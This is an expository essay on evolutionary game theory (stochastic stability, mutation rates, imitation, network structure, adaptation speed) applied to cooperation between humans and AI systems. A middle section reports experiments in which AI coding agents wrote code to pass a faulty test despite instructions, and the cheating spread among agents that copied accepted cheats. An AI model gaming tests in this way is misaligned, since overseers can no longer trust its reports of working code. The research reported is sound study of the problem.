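Mutation counting treats a disastrous mistake as no less likely than a trivial one. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, compares this rule with two others. In the logit rule, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff it loses. In the probit rule, which adds normally distributed noise to the payoffs, mistakes that lose a lot of payoff are rarer still.

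These rules can select different equilibria. In one of Sandholm's examples, a new strategy's payoff is 1 lower than the old one's until two thirds of the population have adopted it, and *k* higher after that. When all mistakes are equally likely, the old strategy is selected however large *k* is, because its basin of attraction covers two thirds of the range. Under logit, the new strategy is selected once *k* exceeds 2, and under probit once *k* exceeds about 1.4. Some forms of cooperation with AI might likewise bring large benefits only when most parties take part. Whether those benefits would make the cooperation last depends on whether the parties are more careful when more is at stake.

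Sandholm also shows that the choice among such rules makes no difference if, for any given margin, one strategy leads by more than that margin over at least as wide a range of population states as the other does. Guard meets this condition. It leads by more than 1 when fewer than 40 percent of the others cooperate, while Cooperate leads by more than 1 only when more than 80 percent do, and the comparison also favors Guard at every other margin. When payoffs come from random pairwise meetings, the condition reduces to risk dominance. Someone who objects to all-Guard's victory would therefore have to question something other than how the chance of a mistake depends on the payoff lost.

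### Populations that imitate

Imitators can only copy strategies they see, while best responders can work out that a strategy would do well even if nobody is using it. The usual model of imitation in a finite population is the Moran process. At each step, an individual chosen with probability proportional to its fitness reproduces, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. Reproduction here can stand for copying, as it can in the replicator equation.

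Without mutations, chance eventually eliminates all types but one. The fixation probability is the chance that the survivor is the type that started as a single mutant. Let *n* be the size of the population and *r*ⱼ the fitness of a resident divided by that of a mutant when there are *j* mutants. Then the fixation probability is

ρ = 1 / (1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + … + *r*₁*r*₂⋯*r*ₙ₋₁).

If mutants and residents are equally fit, every *r*ⱼ is 1 and the mutant's chance is 1/*n*. Early disadvantages lower the mutant's chance the most, because *r*₁ appears in every term after the first.

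Applying this to Cooperate–Guard requires adding 1 to every payoff, because a lone Cooperator would otherwise have a fitness of 0 and could never reproduce. In a population of 10, a single Guard among Cooperators has a 9.5 percent chance of taking over, slightly below the neutral 10 percent. A single Cooperator among Guards has only a 0.45 percent chance.

*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) shows how to calculate the long-run shares from these probabilities. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012) explains that when mutations are rare enough, each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Nearly all the time, then, everyone in the population uses the same strategy, and one needs to track only the moves from one shared strategy to another. The rate of each move is the rate at which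 mutants with the new strategy appear times the probability that such a mutant takes over. For 100 players with 10 strategies, this reduces more than four trillion possible states to 10.

If both kinds of mutation are equally common, the ratio of the two fixation probabilities gives the ratio of the shares of time spent in each state. A population of 10 spends about 95.5 percent of its time in all-Guard and 4.5 percent in all-Cooperate, even as the mutation rate goes to zero. Both states are stochastically stable because, under imitation, a single mutant can overturn either. With 100 players, all-Cooperate's share is still positive but only about 3 in 100 billion.

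Population size can also change which state is most common over time. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each a strict equilibrium, that pay 1, 2.5 and 4 when everyone uses the same one. A population of 10 spends 72 percent of the time in the worst of the three states and 22 percent in the best. A population of 50 spends 8 percent of the time in the worst and 92 percent in the best.

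Imitation doesn't always favor the risk-dominant strategy either. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) proves that this strategy can lose in large populations even if it also pays everyone more. The paper's criterion compares the average logarithm of each strategy's fitness across all possible mixtures of the population. Cooperate's fitness varies a great deal with the mixture, and taking logarithms penalizes variation. Cooperate would win among best responders if guarding paid less than 2.5, but in the Moran process, with 1 added to every payoff, guarding would have to pay less than about 2.16. Between those values, cooperation is both risk-dominant and better for everyone, but imitators end up guarding.

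Humans and AI systems are two populations, and *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends Fudenberg and Imhof's reduction to that case. The calculation is simpler because a mutant on one side meets only members of the other side, who all use the same strategy. Suppose there are 10 humans and 10 AIs, each group follows its own Moran process, and the payoffs are the same as before. The system then spends only about 1/6,800 as much time in both-Cooperate as in both-Guard, compared with about 1/220 in a single population of 20. In a single population, Cooperators benefit from one another as soon as there are two of them. With two populations and very rare mutations, one side has to become entirely cooperative while the other still guards, and its Cooperators earn nothing until the other side changes.

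### Which limit comes first

Stochastic stability fixes the population size and lets the mutation rate go to zero. One could instead fix the mutation rate and let the population grow. Sandholm proves that for noisy best responders with two strategies, both approaches give the same result. For imitators, the results can differ, as the economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson had found. Sandholm uses Hawk–Dove to explain why.

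In the Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 2, an injury of −4, and 2 added to every payoff to keep fitness positive, the long-run outcome depends on whether the mutation rate goes to zero before or after the population becomes large. If the mutation rate goes to zero first, chance eliminates either Hawks or Doves before the next mutation, so the population is almost always uniform. A large population then consists entirely of Doves nearly all of the time, even though all-Dove is not an equilibrium, because a lone Hawk does better than every Dove. If the population becomes large first, the result is the half-and-half mixture that replicator dynamics also predicts.

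The two analyses differ on which takes longer, the wait for a mutation or the wait for chance to eliminate one type from the mixture. With these payoffs, every additional 100 players multiply the wait for elimination by roughly 3,000. In a population of thousands, mutations would have to be unrealistically rare for the first analysis to apply. Best responders avoid the problem because a player surrounded by Doves will choose Hawk even if it has never seen a Hawk.

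Aydin Mohseni examines this kind of conflict in *Stochastic Stability and Disagreements between Dynamics* (2022). The replicator equation describes the expected behavior of the Moran process, yet the two can disagree. Mohseni traces the divergence to the standard techniques for analyzing the two models and to their different idealizations, and concludes that stochastic stability analysis has problems in a broad class of games. In Hawk–Dove, for example, the models can disagree because the replicator equation leaves out chance, as if the population were infinite, while the usual analysis of the Moran process makes mutations so rare that chance has unlimited time to act. Either idealization can mislead, because real populations are finite and keep mutating.

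Stability also depends on how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) notes that in small populations, being an ESS is neither necessary nor sufficient for evolutionary stability. A definition for finite populations therefore also requires that selection oppose takeover by a mutant, so the mutant's fixation probability must be below the neutral 1/*n*. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof, 2006) shows that the original and finite-population definitions apply at opposite extremes of one product, population size times selection strength. When this product is large, selection never favors replacing one strict equilibrium with another. When it is small but the population is large, selection favors replacement if mutants begin to do better than residents before they reach a third of the population.

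In Skyrms's stag hunt, hunting hare does better once more than a quarter of the hunters do it. Under weak selection, hare hunters are therefore more likely to take over a population of stag hunters than by chance alone, even though all-stag is an ESS. All-Cooperate is slightly safer, because Guards do better only once they exceed 40 percent of the population. Selection among AI systems would be weak if customers chose them mainly for reasons unrelated to how the systems treat others, such as price. All-Cooperate would then pass this test, but all-stag would not.

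The replicator equation approximates a large enough population well over a fixed period. Morandotti and Orlando (2025) prove that it is the large-population limit of the Moran process when selection is weak. For the longer run, Harper and Fryer (2013), in *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations*, keep the mutation rate above zero and look for peaks in the stationary distribution, meaning states more common than their neighbors. In their examples, the peaks capture the evolutionarily stable states. With a suitably low mutation rate, the distribution for a large Hawk–Dove population has a peak near the even mixture, and the distribution for a Cooperate–Guard population has a peak near each end, with the all-Guard peak far higher.

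For Cooperate–Guard, taking the limits in either order favors all-Guard in a large population. The order matters much more for forecasts that humans and AI will settle into a mixture of conflict and restraint. An analysis of imitators that makes mutations vanish first gives that mixture no long-run share, even if it recovers from every ordinary disturbance. That result is a reason to expect the mixture to fail only if mutations really are rarer than the loss of a whole type of behavior by chance.

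## How mutation rates and directions change the verdict

All-Guard wins in the long run because leaving it takes 60 mistakes, while leaving all-Cooperate takes only 40. Comparing these numbers makes sense if mistakes are about equally likely in both states. If mutation rates can vary freely from state to state, the population can end up in any state where it could have settled without mutations.

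Bergin and Lipman (1996) proved this in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* for finite populations and a very broad class of adjustment rules. Without mutations, a Cooperate–Guard population stays in whichever equilibrium it reaches first, so the long-run forecast could be all-Guard, all-Cooperate or any division of probability between them. For each of these forecasts, there are arbitrarily small mutation rates that bring the stationary distribution as close to it as one likes. How mutations alter behavior hardly matters, provided that they make every state reachable and that their effects fade as the rates go to zero.

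The proof fixes the sum of the equilibria's mutation rates at a tiny number and varies how it is divided among them. If only one equilibrium has a rate of zero, the population eventually reaches that equilibrium and stays there. The long-run shares change continuously with the rates between such extremes, and a fixed-point argument shows that they take every possible combination of values.

In the Cooperate–Guard game with 100 players, suppose that players err with probability ε in all-Guard's basin but only ε² in all-Cooperate's. The probability of leaving all-Guard is still on the order of ε⁶⁰. Leaving all-Cooperate takes 40 mistakes, each with probability ε², so its probability is on the order of ε⁸⁰. This reverses the earlier result and makes all-Cooperate the only stochastically stable state. With ε at 1 percent, the population spends about 10⁴⁰ times as long there as in all-Guard. Replacing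 the exponent 2 with any number above 3/2 would also make all-Cooperate the only stochastically stable state. Bergin and Lipman find the same threshold in an example whose basins also split 60 to 40.

They suggest that the rates might differ in this way because people have little reason to experiment where everyone already gets the highest possible payoff, while people in the worse equilibrium may experiment in the hope of reaching the better one. The rates could also differ in the other direction. If years of successful cooperation made people careless about checking AI systems, faults would be more common in all-Cooperate and all-Guard's advantage would grow.

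### Where mistakes come from

Bergin and Lipman concluded that mutation rates need a theory behind them. Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, supplied one. Their players can make mistakes rarer by taking more care, but care is costly, and the cost of avoiding mistakes altogether is infinite. Each player therefore takes more care until the extra effort costs more than it saves. With one of the paper's cost functions, the player errs with probability

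ε = δ / (δ + *L*),

where *L* is the average loss from an error and δ is the weight of the cost of care.

Suppose that a Cooperate–Guard player who errs picks a strategy at random. The average loss is 1 in all-Cooperate and 1.5 in all-Guard. With δ at 0.01, players err 0.99 percent of the time in all-Cooperate and 0.66 percent of the time in all-Guard. As care takes less effort, the ratio of the two rates approaches 1.5, so both rates go to zero at the same speed. Bergin and Lipman's reversal requires rates that go to zero at different speeds, so a constant ratio leaves the stochastically stable state unchanged.

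In this model all-Guard's basin is both wider and harder to leave. The same holds for the risk-dominant equilibrium of any symmetric two-strategy coordination game, because a player who deviates alone from that equilibrium loses more. The 2005 article *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* argues that this result is driven by the assumption that players think about payoff losses when they choose their mutation rates, not by the cost of care.

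That assumption seems to be the main point of disagreement. A player who deviates alone loses 2 in all-Cooperate and 3 in all-Guard, so players who try to avoid losses err less in all-Guard. But players get 5 in all-Cooperate and 3 in all-Guard, so players who experiment when they are dissatisfied deviate less in all-Cooperate. Software faults probably resemble the errors in van Damme and Weibull's model. A company that changes its policy on AI because it is disappointed with the current one looks more like an experimenter.

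The logit rule, which also makes mistakes rarer when they lose more payoff, is an intermediate case. Mistakes that lose different amounts then vanish at different speeds, as Bergin and Lipman's argument requires, but the rule still selects all-Guard, as Sandholm's results imply. With 100 players, the mistakes needed to reach the tipping point lose a total of about 91 units of payoff starting from all-Guard, compared with 41 starting from all-Cooperate.

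With two populations, the outcome also depends on which one makes mistakes. Van Damme and Weibull give an example in which two populations must coordinate on one of two arrangements. The first population gets 2 from one arrangement and 1 from the other, the second gets the reverse, and both get nothing if they fail to coordinate. Suppose that only the second population errs. Members of the first abandon the arrangement they prefer only after at least two thirds of the behavior they observe is mistaken, but they abandon the other after only one third. In the long run, the arrangement preferred by the population that never errs prevails. If AI systems made far fewer accidental mistakes than humans, this kind of selection would favor conventions that suit the AI systems.

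### Deviating on purpose

People often break with a convention because they want a better one. In the model of Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, players sometimes depart from their best reply, but only toward strategies that would benefit them if enough others followed. They have in mind cases such as employers who lock out workers with high demands.

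In the main example, two populations choose among three contracts and get nothing when their choices differ. If the two populations are humans and AIs, the payoffs are as follows.

| Contract | Each human gets | Each AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 |
| B | 12 | 20 |
| C | 36 | 1 |

If deviations are accidental, contract B is stochastically stable. Contract A breaks down if only about 12 percent of the AIs choose C by mistake, because humans gain so much from C that they switch at once. The AIs' mistakes cause this shift even though it cuts their own payoff from 60 to 1. Contract C is even more fragile, since about 5 percent of humans choosing B by mistake is enough to make the AIs switch to B.

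If deviations are deliberate, no AI pushes for C. Humans can leave A only by pushing for a better contract themselves, and the AIs do not give in until 75 percent of humans demand B. A move from B back to A takes a push by about 71 percent of the AIs. The stochastically stable contract is now A, the worst of the three for humans. When the populations are equally large, deliberate deviation favors the contract with the highest product of payoffs (300 for A, 240 for B and 36 for C).

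Frequent deviation helps a population when it is deliberate, although it hurts when it is accidental. Naidu and colleagues find that the side that deviates more often and has fewer members is favored, since a small group is more likely to exceed the critical share by chance. AIs could have this advantage of size even if AI agents came to outnumber humans, because thousands of copies that act on one decision count as a single member for this purpose.

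In bargaining games where a side that asks for less than is available still receives what it asked for, accidental and intentional deviations select the same outcome. In Cooperate–Guard, though, the difference between them is as large as it could be. A Guard may try cooperating because everyone would get 5 if enough others did the same, but a Cooperator has no such reason to guard. If every deviation were deliberate in this sense, the population would eventually reach all-Cooperate and never leave. Accidents, or anyone who profits from conflict, would make leaving possible again.

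### When a mutation rate is small enough

Real mutation rates may not be close enough to zero for stochastic stability to be informative. Suppose that mistakes are ten times rarer in all-Cooperate's basin than in all-Guard's. If that ratio stays constant as both rates approach zero, all-Guard is still the only stochastically stable state. But when the mistake rate is 1 percent in all-Guard's basin and 0.1 percent in all-Cooperate's, the population spends roughly equal time in the two equilibria. If both rates are ten times lower, it spends about 10²⁰ times as long in all-Guard as in all-Cooperate.

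More generally, if mistakes are *k* times rarer in all-Cooperate's basin, all-Guard dominates only once ε is well below 1/*k*². A hundredfold difference would require ε to be well below one in 10,000. To apply the limit, one therefore has to know both that mistakes are rare and how much their frequency varies.

For imitators, the shortcut of tracking only the moves between uniform populations also requires mutations to be rare enough. In a Moran process with 100 players and no difference in fitness, a mutant's type takes over or dies out after about 518 births on average. The few types that take over need about 9,900 births on average. The shortcut should be accurate if fewer than one birth in 100,000 produces a mutation. If one in 100 does, new mutants keep arriving before earlier types have taken over or died out.

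Selection can shorten this wait or, as in the earlier Hawk–Dove example, greatly lengthen it. When mutations are too frequent for the shortcut, one can use the actual mutation rate instead of the limit. *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations* (2015) measures a state's stability by the entropy of the random paths that leave and return to it. In the Moran process with mutation, the results depend jointly on population size, mutation rate and strength of selection.

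### High mutation rates

Frequent mutation can eliminate an equilibrium altogether. Suppose that Cooperators in a large population turn into Guards at a rate *u*, regardless of payoffs. The replicator equation for the share of Cooperators becomes

d*p*/d*t* = *p*[(1 − *p*)(5*p* − 3) − *u*].

When *u* is 0.1, the cooperative equilibrium falls from 100 to 94 percent Cooperators, and the share of Cooperators needed to reach it rises from 60 to 66 percent. At 0.2, the equilibrium and the share needed to reach it are both 80 percent, and at any higher rate all-Guard is the only equilibrium left. This critical rate is low compared with the rate of 2 at which selection removes a small minority of Guards. A related model in *Lines of descent in the deterministic mutation-selection model with pairwise interaction* (2018) also has a critical mutation rate above which only one equilibrium remains.

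If mutation instead turns Guards into Cooperators, the equilibrium near all-Guard disappears once the mutation rate exceeds 0.45. A sustained campaign to persuade Guards to cooperate could therefore move a population away from all-Guard. The campaign could stop once more than 60 percent were cooperating, because selection alone would then keep increasing cooperation.

The same limit matters to engineers who evolve two populations of strategies against each other. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) shows that if mutation is weak enough relative to selection, such a system will very probably keep an equilibrium it has found for a time that grows exponentially with population size. Roughly, if selection raises the share of pairs at the equilibrium from 10 to 20 percent, mutation must leave more than half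 of the selected pairs unchanged. With stronger mutation, the populations can quickly lose the equilibrium almost completely.

One set of language-model experiments seems to suggest that mutation can make a population steadier. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Six began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase higher-scoring strategies gained agents at the expense of the others. In one tournament, the researchers put an agent that plays at random back into the population in every phase.

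The instability score measures how far the numbers of each type moved from one phase to the next. When each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last, the tournament with mutation scored 1.58, the same models without mutation scored 1.82, and older models scored 2.17. Two tournaments with a 25 percent chance were even more stable, scoring 0 and 0.35.

This is very weak evidence that mutation steadies a tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so each score averages four changes. In the tournament with mutation, nothing changed between the last two phases. If one agent had been of a different type at the end, the score would have been 1.93, and this tournament would have been less steady than its closest comparison.

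The tournament with mutation also suggests that players may adapt to mutation. After an opponent exploited it, the Google model cooperated in the next round 3.4 percent of the time without mutation and 11.0 percent with it. For the OpenAI model, the figure rose from 15.5 to 23.4 percent. A different mix of opponents could explain part of the change. Most of the theoretical models discussed so far leave out this kind of adaptation.

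### Mutations that happen together

A faulty update that changes every agent on a model can drastically shorten the life of an arrangement. If 100 Cooperators each err independently 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least 40 err at once is about 10⁻⁵². Suppose that 40 of them run on one model, and that each period carries a one-in-a-million chance of an update that turns all 40 into Guards. That update is about 10⁴⁶ times as likely as the independent mistakes. All-Cooperate should then last about a million periods, though someone who counted only independent mistakes would consider it practically permanent. Making individual agents more reliable would not help much, because the shared fault would remain.

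A shared update can end all-Cooperate more easily than all-Guard. If the largest model runs between 40 and 59 of the agents, one update can end all-Cooperate but not all-Guard. If it runs 60 or more, one update can end either. A developer whose model runs that many agents could also deliberately move the population out of all-Guard, so the developer's intentions would matter more than the size of the basins.

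Some changes in AI agents are more gradual, such as drift in the written principles they revise for themselves. Agents can also change together without any update, by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents whose weights never changed. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

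Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated, but when it contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent did. If 16 agents each had an independent 7 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least half would cheat is about four in a million, but after one accepted cheat, at least half would normally do so.

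These figures are close to a direct measurement of the state-dependent mutation rates in Bergin and Lipman's theorem. One could also treat the copying as part of the adjustment rule and count only the first cheat as a mutation. Either way, far fewer agents must err independently than end up cheating.

In teams, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so the first cheat was not always rare. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents that saw this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

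Catching cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterward. After a teammate's warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabeled, compared with 82 percent when the record labeled it as accepted.

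Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Copying may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent.

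It is unclear how far these results extend to agents in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so a mixture of models might limit a cheat that would spread widely among copies of one model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which bad behavior seems to have spread among agents through a message board. But the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

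How long the habit lasts seems to depend on what agents retain from earlier problems. On a new problem in the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again (70 percent) than those that had started with an empty record (32 percent). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or the data used to train later models.

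## How population structure and unequal speeds change the verdict

Each agent in Vaid's networks saw the work of only six others. Most of the earlier models describe a mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A new strategy in a mixed population needs many adopters before anyone else has a reason to follow, but a small group can be enough when players meet only a few neighbors.

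### A ring of neighbors

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, compared populations in which anyone can meet anyone with populations in which players meet only those near them. Suppose 100 players of the Cooperate–Guard game stand in a ring, and each uses the same strategy against both neighbors. A player with one cooperating and one guarding neighbor averages 2.5 by cooperating and 3 by guarding, so one guarding neighbor is enough to make guarding the better reply.

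Two adjacent Guards can therefore convert the whole ring. Neither switches back, because each has the other as a neighbor. The Cooperators on either side switch, then the next two, and so on. Even a lone Guard usually succeeds if players revise one at a time in random order. It fails only if it reconsiders before either neighbor does, which happens one time in three.

Guard is the stochastically stable state in the mixed population too, so the ring changes only how long players take to reach it. With a mistake rate of 1 percent, a mixed population of 100 that starts in all-Cooperate stays there for about 10⁵² revisions on average. On the ring, most players are guarding after roughly 1,000 revisions, or ten per player, and a ring of a million players would need no more revisions per player. Ellison concluded that history largely determines how large mixed populations play, but that evolutionary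 forces may decide the outcome when players interact with few neighbors.

The ring also makes the forecast less sensitive to how mistake rates differ between states. Bergin and Lipman could change the forecast from all-Guard to all-Cooperate by making mistakes much rarer in all-Cooperate, with probability ε² instead of ε. On the ring, a single such mistake can still end all-Cooperate. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010) shows that the number of mistakes needed to leave all-Guard grows with the size of the ring, and here it is at least 50. The probability of leaving is then on the order of ε² for all-Cooperate and at most ε⁵⁰ for all-Guard, so the forecast is still all-Guard by a wide margin.

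Local interaction also limits the damage from strategies that nobody would choose on purpose. Suppose players could also sabotage, which is always worst for the saboteur and hurts Guards far more than Cooperators. In a mixed population, one saboteur can make every Guard switch to cooperating, and they keep cooperating after the sabotage stops. On the ring, only the saboteur's two neighbors switch, and the surrounding Guards soon cause them to switch back.

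*Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008) shows that neither the number of neighbors nor the number of links determines how fast a population changes. Suppose that everyone has four neighbors, so it takes two Guards to convert a Cooperator. If those neighbors are the nearest four on a ring, three adjacent Guards will spread, because the next player along is a neighbor of two of them. If the links are random, a Cooperator linked to any of the three Guards is usually linked to only one, and keeps cooperating. Speed also depends on the game. According to *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012), when players adjust a quantity toward their neighbors' average instead of choosing between two strategies, they agree faster in a mixed population than on a ring.

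*Fuzzy Conventions* (2021) credits Peski with showing that the risk-dominant strategy is stochastically stable on any network when agents best-respond and rarely err. But in the simulations in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010), stag-hunt populations settled on one strategy, the other, or a lasting mixture of both. One possible reason for the difference is that simulations end well before the long run that the theorem describes.

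### Imitation on a network

Players on the same ring who imitate their neighbors tend toward Cooperate. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) uses death–birth updating, in which a player picked at random drops its strategy and copies a neighbor's. The player is more likely to copy a neighbor who earns more.

At the boundary between a long row of Cooperators and a long row of Guards, when the last Cooperator in the row revises, it compares a Cooperator neighbor who earned 10 from two meetings with a Guard neighbor who earned 6. When the first Guard revises, it compares a Cooperator who earned 5 with a Guard who earned 6. The first comparison favors Cooperate by 4 and the second favors Guard by 1, so the row of Cooperators grows on average. A best responder at the same boundary ignores what its neighbors earn. It would get 5 by cooperating and 6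 by guarding, so it guards.

The same comparison works for other payoffs. Let *a* be the payoff when both players cooperate, *b* a Cooperator's payoff against a Guard, *c* a Guard's payoff against a Cooperator, and *d* the payoff when both guard. The two comparisons add up to

(2*a* − *c* − *d*) + (*a* + *b* − 2*d*) = 3*a* + *b* − *c* − 3*d*,

and Cooperators gain ground when this is positive. For a large network in which everyone has *k* neighbors, the condition becomes

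σ*a* + *b* > *c* + σ*d*, where σ = (*k* + 1)/(*k* − 1).

The structure coefficient σ gives extra weight to what players earn from their own type, because copying neighbors leaves players with the same strategy next to each other. In a large mixed population, σ is 1 and the condition reduces to risk dominance.

| Neighbors | σ | σ*a* + *b* | *c* + σ*d* | Selection favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 3 | 15 | 12 | Cooperate |
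| 3 | 2 | 10 | 9 | Cooperate |
| 4 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 8 | Cooperate |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Neither |
| 6 | 1.4 | 7 | 7.2 | Guard |
| 10 | 1.22 | 6.11 | 6.67 | Guard |

Cooperate's advantage in the first rows may be small, because the rule assumes weak selection, under which the favored strategy may be the more common one only slightly more than half the time. By contrast, best responders on the ring almost always guard when mistakes are rare.

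The result also depends on whether the vacancy comes before or after the copying. Under birth–death updating, players reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and each offspring replaces a random neighbor. Only the two players at the boundary between Cooperators and Guards can move that boundary. The Cooperator there earns 5 and the Guard earns 6, so Guard advances. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) proves that σ is 1 under this rule, however few neighbors each player has.

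Players in real networks rarely all have the same number of neighbors. Simulations by Nowak and colleagues suggest that one can use the average if the number does not vary too much. This fails for a star, in which one central player is linked to all the others. The average there is just under two, which would suggest a σ of about 3, but the exact value is 1. For less regular networks, *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) computed σ for each of 1.3 million random graphs.

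Some imitators can reach all-Cooperate without a network. In a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo that Weidenholzer describes, players meet at random in a mixed population and copy whichever strategy did best. If two players choose Cooperate by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 5 each, more than any Guard, so everyone copies them. Undoing all-Cooperate would take dozens of mistakes in a population of 100. Rare Cooperators are less likely to spread in the Moran process because it averages payoffs over possible partners, most of whom are Guards.

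It is therefore hard to say in general whether sparse networks help cooperation. They do under death–birth updating, but *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) confirms in numerical tests that dense, clustered networks promote the equilibrium with the higher payoff for everyone, while local, low-dimensional networks such as rings and grids favor the risk-dominant one.

### Evolutionary stability on networks

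An ESS has to resist a few mutants, and on a network those mutants soon form clusters. Under death–birth updating and weak selection, the average mutant has one other mutant among its neighbors. Nowak and colleagues picture the invaders as a row of mutants that ends among the residents, and the resident strategy is stable if the end of the row retreats. Cooperate and Guard both pass this test when each individual has three or more neighbors, so the test is no better at ranking them than the original ESS was.

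*Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Dubey and Chakraborty, October 2026) applies a stricter test to finite random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbors. It uses birth–death updating and the finite-population definition of an ESS, which limits the mutants' fixation probability. A critical degree is the number of neighbors at which a strategy starts or stops meeting that definition.

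Dubey and Chakraborty's formulas make Guard stable in a network of 100 players when each player has at least three neighbors, and Cooperate only when each has at least six. Sparse networks therefore work against Cooperate here, although they help it under death–birth updating. In their own coordination game, only the strategy with the highest payoff against itself is stable in sparse networks. This does not hold in the Cooperate–Guard game. With few neighbors, the condition on fixation comes close to risk dominance, so Guard survives even though Guards earn less from each other than Cooperators do.

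Some strategies are stable only in sparse networks. Dubey and Chakraborty study a version of rock–paper–scissors in which paper earns more against itself than rock or scissors earns against itself. Nothing is stable in a large mixed population, because each strategy loses to another. When each player has few enough neighbors, paper can resist rock and scissors together. An AI agent design that every expert knows how to exploit might survive in the same way if its copies dealt mostly with one another.

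Sparse networks can also undermine a convention. In an extended Hawk–Dove game, the Bourgeois strategy fights for what it already owns and gives way over what others own. It is evolutionarily stable in a well-mixed population when fights are harmful enough, but not in networks where players have too few neighbors. In futures where humans live on income from their property, respect for ownership might therefore depend on how widely people and AIs deal with one another. But the result assumes birth–death updating, and Dubey and Chakraborty leave other update rules for later work.

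### When one side adapts faster

Humans and AI systems also differ in how quickly they change their behavior. Biologists often expect the faster side to gain, as when a parasite evolves faster than its host, and call this the Red Queen effect. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) reports that when a relationship benefits both sides, the slower side is likely to get the larger share.

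In the following game, each side either insists on the larger share or yields. The first number is the human's payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI yields | AI insists |
|---|---|---|
| Human insists | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Human yields | *v*, *v* | 1, 2 |

As in the two-population Hawk–Dove game, replicator dynamics lead to one of two unequal outcomes, and the starting point determines which. If many on both sides insist, everyone would do better by yielding. The faster side yields first, and the slower side then does better by continuing to insist. If few on either side insist, everyone would do better by insisting, and the faster side claims the larger share first. In a book chapter on the same effect, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied, which lets a species commit to its threats.

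Slowness is an advantage only when *v*, the payoff each side gets when both yield, is greater than 1. Insisting does better than yielding only if the proportion of the other side that insists is below (2 − *v*)/(3 − *v*), which is one third when *v* is 1.5 and 60 percent when *v* is 0.5. In the extreme case where AIs adapt almost instantly, humans get the larger share whenever the proportion of humans who insist starts above this threshold. If all starting points are equally likely, this happens two thirds of the time when *v* is 1.5 but only 40 percent of the time when *v* is 0.5.

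*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when rare mutations move the populations between the two outcomes. In that setting, a shorter generation time, the most obvious advantage AIs would have, makes no difference if the two sides are otherwise alike. The faster population is usually the one that moves into an arrangement, but it is also usually the one that breaks out of it, and the two effects cancel. Differences in mutation rate cancel in the same way.

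Selection strength and population size still matter, but their long-run effects are the reverse of their short-run effects. When *v* is well below 1, the side under weaker selection does worse in the short run and better in the long run. When *v* is large, the reverse is true. With 100 members on each side and *v* at 1.5, raising one side's selection strength from just 0.15 to 0.16 makes its preferred outcome 35 percent more common relative to the other.

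The short-run analysis is probably the relevant one for humans and AI. When selection is strong, the time needed to reach the long run grows exponentially with population size, and Veller and colleagues expect large populations to reach one outcome and stay there. Who sets the initial customs between humans and AIs might therefore affect the outcome more than any later difference in speed.

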